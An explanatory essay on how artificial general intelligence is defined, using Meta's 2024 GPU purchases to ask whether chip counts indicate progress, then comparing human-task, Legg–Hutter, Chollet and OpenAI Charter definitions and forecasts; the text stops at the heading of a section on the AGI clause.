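# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether a firm's chip purchases show progress toward it

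## What does a company claim when it buys chips to build AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with human-level ability across a very broad range of tasks. Several large technology companies say they are building one, and they often cite the number of computer chips they own or plan to own. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did so in an Instagram video on 18 January 2024. He wrote in the caption that Meta's long-term vision was to build general intelligence and release it as open source, according to VentureBeat's *Meta is all in on open source AGI, says Zuckerberg*. In the video, he said that by the end of the year Meta would have around 350,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips designed for AI work, or around 600,000 "H100 equivalents" counting its other chips.

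Meta gave a fairly precise number of chips, but Zuckerberg did not say what would count as success. According to the transcript in Creative Collaboration's *Zuckerberg’s AGI remarks follow trend of downplaying AI dangers* (2024), he spoke of "general intelligence" in the video and never used the words "artificial general intelligence". In an interview with The Verge, excerpted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg's New Goal is Creating AGI*, he said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". He cared most that a system have many different capacities, including reasoning and intuition. He expected AGI to arrive gradually and was not sure that any particular threshold would feel profound.

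Zuckerberg's figure of 350,000 H100s was the stock that Meta would hold at the end of 2024, and some of those chips had probably arrived already. Kahn's *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (2024) reported that industry analysts thought Meta took delivery of about 150,000 H100s in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to buy 350K Nvidia GPUs to build artificial general intelligence* (2024), however, described the 350,000 as a planned purchase and put the cost above $9 billion, at $25,000 to $30,000 a chip.

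### Chips, compute and models

A modern AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers in enormous batches. An ordinary computer's central processor can do this, but it is designed to handle many kinds of instruction, largely one after another. An AI chip is less versatile but can do a great many identical, independent calculations at once. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that AI chips work with less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors to process, and get data out of memory faster. CSET put the gain in speed and efficiency over central processors at tens to thousands of times. Most of the chips in question, including the H100, are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images on screens. Google designs an alternative called the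 tensor processing unit (TPU).

"Compute" is the field's word for the computing power that goes into developing or running AI. People use it for two different quantities, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble. One is an amount of work, which researchers count in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The other is capacity, the rate at which a stock of chips could do such work. They are related as distance is to speed:

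total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second for each chip × seconds × share of the peak actually achieved

Zuckerberg's figure of 600,000 H100-equivalents described computing capacity. Firms own a mix of chips, and a simple count would treat a slow old chip the same as a fast new one. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses one method of conversion. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second, divides by the same figure for an H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. 8-bit numbers are short, imprecise numbers that AI developers now use widely. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

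Older chips convert the other way. On Epoch AI's figures the A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, peaks at 624 trillion such operations a second, against roughly 2,000 trillion for the H100, which makes it a little under a third of an H100. If everything in Meta's total apart from the 350,000 H100s had been A100s, the remaining 250,000 equivalents would have stood for close to 800,000 physical chips. The Verge's report, in the extract on Slashdot, gave Meta "almost 600,000 GPUs", which takes the equivalents for a count of objects. (Zuckerberg did not explain in the video how Meta had done its own conversion.)

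At full speed, 600,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁶ in a day. No real data centre gets near this, since chips wait for data and break down. Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy for reasons like these, and its count includes chips that have been delivered but not yet installed. Meta's total was large mainly for its time. Epoch AI later estimated that the main designers of AI chips had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents altogether, more than half of them in 2025. Meta's 600,000 would be about 3% of that.

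How a company uses its chips matters as much as how many it has. In training, a developer feeds a model huge quantities of examples and repeatedly adjusts its stored numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. An H100 can do either, as well as work that has little to do with general intelligence, such as choosing which video to show someone next. The total number of operations is the same in each case, so it doesn't show what the chip was used for.

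Two weeks after the video, Zuckerberg repeated the chip figures to investors and distinguished training compute from Meta's total infrastructure. The most advanced language models had been using roughly ten times as much training compute each year, he said on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), but Meta's training clusters were only part of its infrastructure and the rest was not growing as quickly. Computer Weekly's *Meta ramps up GPUs to get ready for general intelligence* reported that he expected Meta to use ten times as much capacity every year, which confuses the compute used to train one model with a company's total capacity. Companies with cloud businesses also rent out chips they own. Kahn pointed out that Google and Microsoft had to share their H100s with customers, while Meta did not. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) accordingly separates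 the compute that AI developers use from the compute that they own.

A frontier model is one that ranks among the most capable at a given date, so a model can stop being one without changing. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score measures what a finished system did, while a chip count measures equipment and would be the same if the company had not yet trained anything.

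### A cause of progress or a sign of it

People who hear an announcement like Meta's may conclude that the chips will help Meta make better AI, which is a claim about causes and mostly about the future. Or they may conclude that a company buying on this scale must already be close to AGI, which treats the purchase as evidence of where the company stands today.

Zuckerberg made only the causal claim. He said Meta was building the infrastructure to support its aim, and he gave no date for AGI. But Live Science published *Artificial general intelligence* under a headline in which he declared AGI "just moments away". Nothing in the video's transcript supports the headline, and the article's main evidence was the chips.

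A company that buys chips to build AGI is like a family that buys a piano. Nobody in the family can learn to play without an instrument to practise on, so the piano helps to cause any playing that comes later, but nobody plays better on the day it arrives. A neighbour who sees the delivery learns that the family has money and perhaps some ambition, and would have to hear them play to find out how good they are.

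The neighbour could learn more from a piano purchase if people only bought pianos once they already played well. Likewise, a chip purchase is evidence that a company is close to AGI only if a company that is close is more likely to make it than one that is far away. The larger the difference, the stronger the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a firm is close, and that a close firm would buy chips on this scale with a probability of 90%, while a rich firm nowhere near AGI would do so with a probability of 80%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, news of the purchase should move the observer from 10% to about 11%. If the distant firm had only a 10% chance of buying, the same news would move the observer to 50%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether firms have reasons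 to buy chips even when they are not close to AGI.

Meta had at least one reason to buy chips that didn't depend on AGI being near, and Zuckerberg explained it to investors on the Meta call. The company had built too few GPU clusters for Reels, its short-video service. While it was catching up, he decided to build enough capacity for Reels and for another AI service of the same size that he expected later, so that Meta would not run short again. This was ordinary capacity planning by a company with a great deal of advertising revenue, and it would have made sense even if AGI were fifty years away. Charles King, an analyst at Pund-IT, told SiliconANGLE at the time of the video that the purchases were "more indicative of its relative wealth than the potential success of its plans". He noted that Zuckerberg had recently put billions into the metaverse, a virtual-reality project that King regarded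 as a failure so far.

Views inside Meta also show that one of the two claims can be true without the other. According to Kahn, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AGI might be possible eventually but that researchers were a long way from it. VentureBeat reported that he ruled it out for the next five years. Meta was still buying hundreds of thousands of H100s. LeCun could have been wrong about the date, but an outsider looking only at the chip count would not have known about the disagreement.

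A chip purchase can still be informative about a firm's future. If chips help to cause progress, then news that a firm will soon have many more of them is a reason to expect more progress from it in a year or two, provided it uses them well for research and training. This forecast depends entirely on the claim that chips help to cause progress. It is not evidence that the firm had already made progress when it placed the order.

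### Who relies on chip counts

Investors have the most immediate stake. ETCentric's *Meta Combines Research Units to Develop Open-Source AGI* described Zuckerberg's remark to The Verge that Meta's capacity might be larger than any other individual company's as squarely aimed at Wall Street. It is hard to say whether the remark worked. Meta's shares rose 14.5% in after-hours trading on the day of the earnings call, but Fortune (2024) attributed the jump to strong advertising results and the company's first cash dividend. An investor who accepts only the causal claim will see the chips as a bet that may pay off later, while one who takes them as a sign of progress may pay for progress that has not happened. Fortune (2025) observed that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into hardware, so it would be circular to then take that spending as confirmation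 that AGI is near.

Governments pay attention to chips partly because chips are easier to control than software, data and algorithms, which CSET argued make poor targets for export controls. The same reasoning appears in the American debate about selling Hopper chips, the H100's generation, to China. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* notes that earlier generations were used to train frontier models for roughly four years, and infers that Hopper chips would probably remain useful for such training throughout 2026. To restrict sales on these grounds, a government needs only the causal claim that chips contribute to AI progress, but it needs much more to infer a rival's progress from its hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China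 15%. These shares are a rough measure of access to compute, since many of the machines are available remotely and the country that houses one may not be the country that uses it. They are an even rougher measure of how close each country is to AGI.

People who worry about catastrophe want to know how much time is left. In 2023 dozens of prominent figures, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates, signed a statement on reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", which Live Science mentioned in the same article as Meta's chips. Compute appeals to anyone estimating the time left because outsiders can track it, at least roughly, from financial reports and company disclosures, as Epoch AI does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says that discussions about AI progress increasingly depend on compute. But someone who treats each big order as a sign that AGI has nearly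 arrived will raise false alarms, and someone who takes reassurance from chip counts may overlook a laboratory that has fewer chips and better methods.

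## What would "any task a human can do" require of a machine?

Zuckerberg had no one-sentence definition of AGI, but many people in the field do. The most common one is that AGI is a system able to do any task a human can. Nearly every word in that definition must be made more precise before anyone can check whether a machine meets it.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, the earliest known user of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", warned in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that self-replicating molecular factories and advanced AI could each start an arms race, because a military economy that ran without people could grow extremely fast. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially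 any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look closer to modern definitions than it was.

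Gubrud's phrase did not spread. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on attempts to build broadly capable AI. Goertzel thought his working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told this story in a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), and admitted he had found the phrase a little flat. Neither man knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". The book's copyright date is 2007.

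Goertzel avoided the existing term "strong AI" partly because philosophers used it for the claim that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one, and he did not want to commit to that claim. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", also seemed to him an unfair name for a program like Deep Blue, which played chess well.

In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", programs that are good at one speciality such as chess or medical diagnosis. Their AGI would solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains", control itself, and learn from experience. They did not require it to match people at everything.

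*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's September 2026 article in Scientific American, describes how the meaning has shifted since then. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use AGI to mean something superhuman. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together. By that definition, he thinks AGI arrived years ago. Someone who defines AGI as a machine that matches humans at every task can reasonably conclude from the same models that it hasn't arrived.

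### What the wording leaves open

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes him in a survey of definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, lists a stricter version that requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. By the report's own account, language models largely drafted it. FutureSearch, which tracks researchers' forecasts, used another wording in 2026: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans".

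All three wordings confine the test to cognitive work. Read literally, "any task a human can do" also covers physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak once suggested testing a machine by sending it into an unfamiliar kitchen to make a cup of coffee, which nearly everyone can do but which requires finding things in the kitchen. Under a cognitive definition, a company could announce AGI when its model can diagnose a burst pipe from a photograph and explain the repair, even if the model can't do the repair itself.

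The phrase "a human" is even harder to interpret. It may mean at least one human, in which case the machine has to match humanity as a whole. It would need to prove theorems as well as the best mathematicians, interpret in court between any two living languages and write symphonies as well as Beethoven. No person has come close to doing all of this. The phrase could also mean one ordinary person, which would exclude most skilled work, because an ordinary adult would need years of training to do it.

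Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They distinguish a system that beats the sample's median on each of ten mental abilities from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Even the median standard would require a machine to be a better all-rounder than most people. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand, or (1/2)¹⁰, would be above the median on all of them. The real share would be larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it could not exceed half.

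"Can do" is vague as well. Someone who once sank a basketball from the halfway line can do it in one sense, but would probably miss the next attempt. Burnell and colleagues note that a generative AI system may produce very different results when it attempts the same task several times, particularly if the task has many steps. A definition therefore needs a success rate. It also needs a time limit, since a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute. Definitions also differ on cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows a system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human work, while FutureSearch's definition requires it to cost less than human labour.

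Pennachin and Goertzel made learning a condition of intelligence, but Hassabis's sentence does not include it. The difference matters because jobs change, and people learn the new parts as they work. A system that could do every task on today's list but could not learn anything further might pass this year and fail the next. One could answer that "any task" already includes learning an unfamiliar job, since humans can do that. The strict version in Sarma and colleagues' list explicitly includes learning new skills among the tasks, so it does not depend on that interpretation.

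A tester must also decide what counts as the machine. AI companies surround a model with a harness, which is software that manages its memory, tools and actions, and a model often does much better with a good one. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, partly because outsiders often can't separate its components. They concede that the same model can then seem more intelligent with one harness than with another.

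An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an AI system prepares tax returns for small businesses and gets 94% of them right. The median accountant gets 92% right and the best gets 99%. The system takes 20 minutes per return and an accountant takes five hours, but the system uses $600 of computing and the accountant's time costs $250. When the tax rules change, an accountant reads the new guidance in an afternoon, while the system keeps applying the old rules until its developer updates it.

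| Requirement | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the median accountant's accuracy | Pass | 94% against 92% |
| Match the best accountant's accuracy | Fail | 94% against 99% |
| Work faster than an accountant | Pass | 20 minutes against five hours |
| Cost no more than five times as much | Pass | 2.4 times as much |
| Cost less than an accountant | Fail | $600 against $250 |
| Pick up new tax rules without its developer | Fail | It keeps applying the old ones |
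| Sort a client's box of paper receipts | Fail | It has no hands |

The system is the same in every row, yet a company and a critic could honestly disagree about whether it had matched human accountants. Requiring every return to be correct would not resolve the disagreement, because the accountants would fail that test too.

### "Any" and "most"

The common definition covers every task humans can do, not just tax returns. It requires the machine to do each one at least as well as the chosen human. A single failure shows that a machine doesn't meet this definition, but no finite number of successes can prove that it does, because it might fail at the next task.

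Statistics can reduce this problem a little. If a system attempts n tasks drawn at random and passes them all, one can be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 3/n of the whole set. After 1,000 straight passes, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If human work contained a million distinct tasks (a made-up number), that would still leave up to 3,000 that the machine could not do. The calculation also assumes that somebody can draw tasks at random from a complete list of everything people do. No such list exists, and people keep inventing new tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly object that definitions based on performance would require testing an ever-growing and poorly defined set of tasks.

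If "any" is taken strictly, sceptics need only one task that a child can do and the machine cannot, and if developers fix that, they can look for another. This may be why few people state the definition without a hedge. Gubrud wrote "essentially any", Hassabis said "pretty much any", and the strictest wording in Sarma and colleagues' list is still "virtually all". These hedges keep a single trivial counterexample from disqualifying a machine, but they don't specify how many exceptions would.

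The claim that a machine can do most tasks a human can do is easier to test than the claim that it can do any of them. If a system succeeds on 240 of 400 randomly chosen tasks, or 60%, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the share of all tasks it can do is very probably above half. One more failure would hardly change that result, and a finite test can support the claim as well as undermine it.

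If a definition requires "most" tasks rather than "any" task, somebody has to decide what "most" counts. In many operations, an anaesthetist spends most of the time watching a stable patient. A machine that could handle 95% of those minutes would do most of the job by time, but no hospital would leave it alone in the theatre, because patients need the anaesthetist for the other 5%. A system can also meet a "most" standard while being far above humans at some tasks and far below them at others, so a firm might get past the halfway mark because of the tasks its models already do well. Sarma and colleagues see the same weakness in OpenAI's charter, which refers to most economically valuable work without settling which tasks qualify or how many make up "most".

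The Forecasting Research Institute's definition combines the two. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It can fall short on up to 10% of those tasks in each occupation, but if it misses the 90% threshold in even one occupation, it does not count as AGI.

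### How much the definition moves the date

The institute put this definition to a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, gave the institute a median year of 2047.

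People often quote 2050 without the "if". By the experts' figures, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). It would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, in about 2057 if that chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions, but it is noticeably later than 2050.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for what it calls "weakly general AI" was 23 August 2028 as of 26 July 2026, almost 22 years before the experts' conditional median. The median for the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was October 2027 in February 2025 and April 2027 by the end of that August, when the middle half of the forecasts ran from January 2026 to June 2030. Over the next eleven months, the median moved sixteen months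 later, while AI models improved a great deal.

Sarma and colleagues explain that dates on forecasting sites tend to be early because the sites replace the broad idea of AGI with concrete criteria, so that questions can be settled, and narrower criteria are usually easier to meet. Metaculus also runs a harder question, about the first "general AI system", and its median in July 2026 was October 2032. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that even this harder definition is both too strict and too lax. It includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, but omits long projects and new scientific ideas, so a system might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

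The forecasters also differ, so the definition does not account for all 22 years. 80,000 Hours describes Metaculus users as unusually interested in AI. It also reports that 33 superforecasters, answering in 2022 with Metaculus's harder definition, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In February 2025, Metaculus users working from the same definition gave a 50% chance by July 2032. Some of that difference is due to timing, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out and changed many people's minds.

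Comparisons within one group of forecasters are cleaner. On Metaculus, moving from the weaker definition to the stronger one adds about four years. The effect was much larger in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss. The median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while the date for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how the questions were framed and partly to a difference in target, since they take full automation to involve economic deployment as well as capability. They also define high-level machine intelligence inconsistently, in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Under the first definition, it is hard to see which jobs machines would still have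 to learn during those 69 years.

Some people who seem to disagree about timing are therefore predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because the researcher is predicting when a system will first exist in a laboratory and the economist is predicting when employers will have reorganised around it.

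### Are humans general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, object to using humans as the standard. They argue that humans are not generally intelligent, so a machine that copied the human range would not be either. Evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive, such as walking, seeing and dealing with one another. These tasks feel easy to people but are hard for computers. Chess feels hard, but it's not difficult to write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever. They conclude that people are bad at chess, and that Carlsen is good at it only compared with other people. They say humans feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

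Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. They consider the human brain general in a more modest sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so a person can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

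They seem to be right about that, but the AGI pioneers had already granted it. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote in their opening chapter that human intelligence is "not all that general", and Goertzel has since said that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. The pioneers used "general" as a matter of degree. A person who can cook, argue, drive and learn Portuguese is more general than a chess program, even if neither can solve most of the problems a mathematician could write down.

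The common definition, "any task a human can do", uses people to specify a set of tasks, so it doesn't require humans to be general in any deeper sense. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, two groups of researchers use human-based definitions because humans are the only available example of general intelligence. An engineer can watch what people do, measure how well they do it and give a machine the same work, which isn't possible with an ideal mind that solves all possible problems.

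Goldfeder and colleagues expect critics to call this a quarrel over a word, and they reply that words matter when they name the goal of an entire field. They have a point, because a field that aims only to match humans may neglect valuable tasks that no human can do. They would rather aim for systems that quickly learn to outperform people at important tasks and can also do tasks that people can't. That is an argument for choosing a different target, but the human target is still usable if its definition specifies which humans, which tasks and how well the machine must do them.

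## How do other definitions of AGI differ?

Some definitions of AGI don't start from a list of things people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count, from everything a computer could simulate to work that somebody pays for. A system can easily meet one definition and score close to zero on another. For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on how the two companies defined AGI.

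### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, later tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and looked for what they had in common. Most described someone pursuing a goal in an environment they did not fully know beforehand. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed this as a formula.

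An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them with an observation and a reward, which is a number. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player should eventually notice and change the guess. The score of an agent is:

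Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and μ is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, averaged over chance.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward in it can never exceed 1.

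The cap on rewards lets Legg and Hutter avoid choosing how patient an intelligent agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Under the cap, the rewards in a game that might go on forever have to shrink over time, and how fast they shrink determines how long exploring is worthwhile.

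Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. An all-rounder that earned 0.4 in all three would score about 0.063, some 64 times as much. Deep Blue gets a very low score for the same reason, because it only plays chess. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a program that keeps a table of what each action has earned after each observation and usually repeats the best one. Almost every environment has some regularity that such a table would capture.

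Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would not be a correct answer on any intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason by Occam's razor to do well on average.

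Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find an environment's complexity, K, one would have to check every program shorter than the known description to see whether it describes the same environment. Some of those programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify every program that never stops. A programmer who finds a short description therefore knows that K is at most the length of that description, but usually can't show that no shorter one exists.

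Legg and Hutter accept this and defend the formula as a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which nobody can fully check either. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good argument, and it also counts against any definition of AGI that consists of a fixed list of exams. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to bring the definition closer to a usable test, but noted that the measure is "only asymptotically computable".

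The score also depends on the language the programs are written in. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translator between them, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But a 10-bit change in K changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, so two researchers using different languages could rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter themselves described a case in which following the razor gets someone killed. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, handing it over whenever the player answers "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering "yes" every time, but when the player says "yes"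 to that note, the stranger draws a gun and shoots. Legg and Hutter reply that "yes" was still the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. Their reply assumes that simpler patterns are more likely to continue, so someone who doubts the razor has no reason to accept it.

A more serious limitation is that the formula sets no score at which a system counts as AGI. It has a theoretical maximum, reached by an ideal agent called AIXI that no computer could run, but Legg and Hutter do not know how far below that maximum people would score. Because much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses, they wonder whether a person's score would be all that high compared with some machine learning algorithms. Even if a firm could measure its model's score, it would still not know whether the model could replace an accountant.

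Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible because no machine with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. This would be a good reason not to aim for the maximum score, but it is a weaker objection to the formula itself, which would give even a very modest program a partial score.

### How quickly a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) also wanted a formal definition of intelligence, but he thought AI researchers had put too much weight on skill at particular tasks. In the 1970s, many people believed that a machine could play chess at the top level only if it could plan, reason and learn as people do. Deep Blue beat the world's best player in 1997 without these humanlike abilities. Its builders had learned how to make a chess program, but neither that knowledge nor the program was much use beyond similar board games.

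François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and less experience to become good at tasks that nobody prepared it for. The contribution of a single task to a system's score is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that the system already has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the simplest program that handles every training example perfectly needs extensive changes to handle the test. Chollet then averages over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to those that people value more.

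Suppose two people who have never played cards learn the same card game. One wins 60% of the time after 20 games, and the other needs 2,000 games to reach that level. They would then do equally well in a tournament, but by Chollet's measure the quick learner is far more intelligent.

With unlimited training data, a developer can produce skill with hardly any of this efficiency. Chollet's example is a table that stores situations together with good responses. For a new situation, it returns the response stored with the most similar one. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, because almost every situation in the game would be close to a stored one. Those entries would not help with a second game. In the formula, generalisation difficulty falls to about zero because training covers everything in the test, and the score falls with it, however skilled the table is.

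Unlimited prior knowledge has the same effect. If an engineer works out the answers to an IQ test and types them into a program, the program will do very well on that test. Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, since the engineer did all the thinking. He calls the fixed product of learning a "skill program", which he says has skill, and he attributes intelligence only to the process that produced it.

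Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible agent, but Chollet thinks intelligence has no meaning until someone specifies the range of tasks the agent should be able to learn. People can find a nearly optimal short route through a small set of points just by looking, but they do badly when asked for the longest route. Chollet takes this as a sign that human intelligence is specialised, as Goldfeder and colleagues later did, but he concludes that researchers should openly compare machines with people, because human tasks are the only range they can currently assess in a meaningful way. Goldfeder and colleagues call "general" in "a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, but Chollet, like the AGI pioneers, treats generality as a matter of degree.

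Chollet also seems to disagree with Legg and Hutter about Occam's razor, but the conflict is smaller than it looks because Legg and Hutter apply the razor to an agent's theories about its environment, not to its plans for acting in it. In one of Chollet's examples, a system sees a point at −0.75 labelled "false" and a point at 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than the shortest summary of the past. An agent that follows Legg and Hutter's version of the razor can still prepare in this way, by favouring simple theories while storing extra information in case they are wrong.

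Chollet's definition suggests which systems will cope when jobs change, since a system that needed a huge number of examples to learn one skill may need about as many to learn another. But his formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on shortest-program lengths, so nobody can compute it exactly, and he recommends approximations. It's also hard to apply to a large language model, because everything the model learned before attempting a task counts as priors, and outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles called ARC, a predecessor of today's ARC-AGI tests. The puzzles are meant to limit this problem by assuming only basic knowledge that nearly all people share.

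*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, includes a speaker who accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Legg and Hutter had noticed a similar difficulty with older definitions. A young child learns quickly but can do little, and people disagree about whether the child is more or less intelligent than an adult, though someone hiring an accountant would choose the adult. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only true one, and he agrees that skill is a good target for a developer who wants only that skill.

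### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would change the economy a great deal even if they learned slowly. The idea is older than OpenAI. Goldfeder and colleagues quote the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do.

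The wording is fairly demanding. "Highly autonomous" rules out a program that does excellent work only while a person checks every step, and "outperform" means that equalling humans is not enough. Paraphrases tend to lose these requirements. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable cognitive tasks, done at least as well as a human would. That version leaves out physical work and requires only that a system match humans.

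The word "most" in the Charter's definition is vague, and the work that counts as economically valuable also changes as machines improve. Before electronic computers, firms employed people to do arithmetic. Machines now do vastly more arithmetic than those clerks did, but hardly anyone is paid to do it, so a list of valuable human work drawn up today would barely include it. If the list is always kept current, tasks will keep leaving it after machines take them over, and machines may never outperform people at most of what is left. Using the list from a fixed year would solve this, but the Charter's definition does not specify one.

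#### The AGI clause

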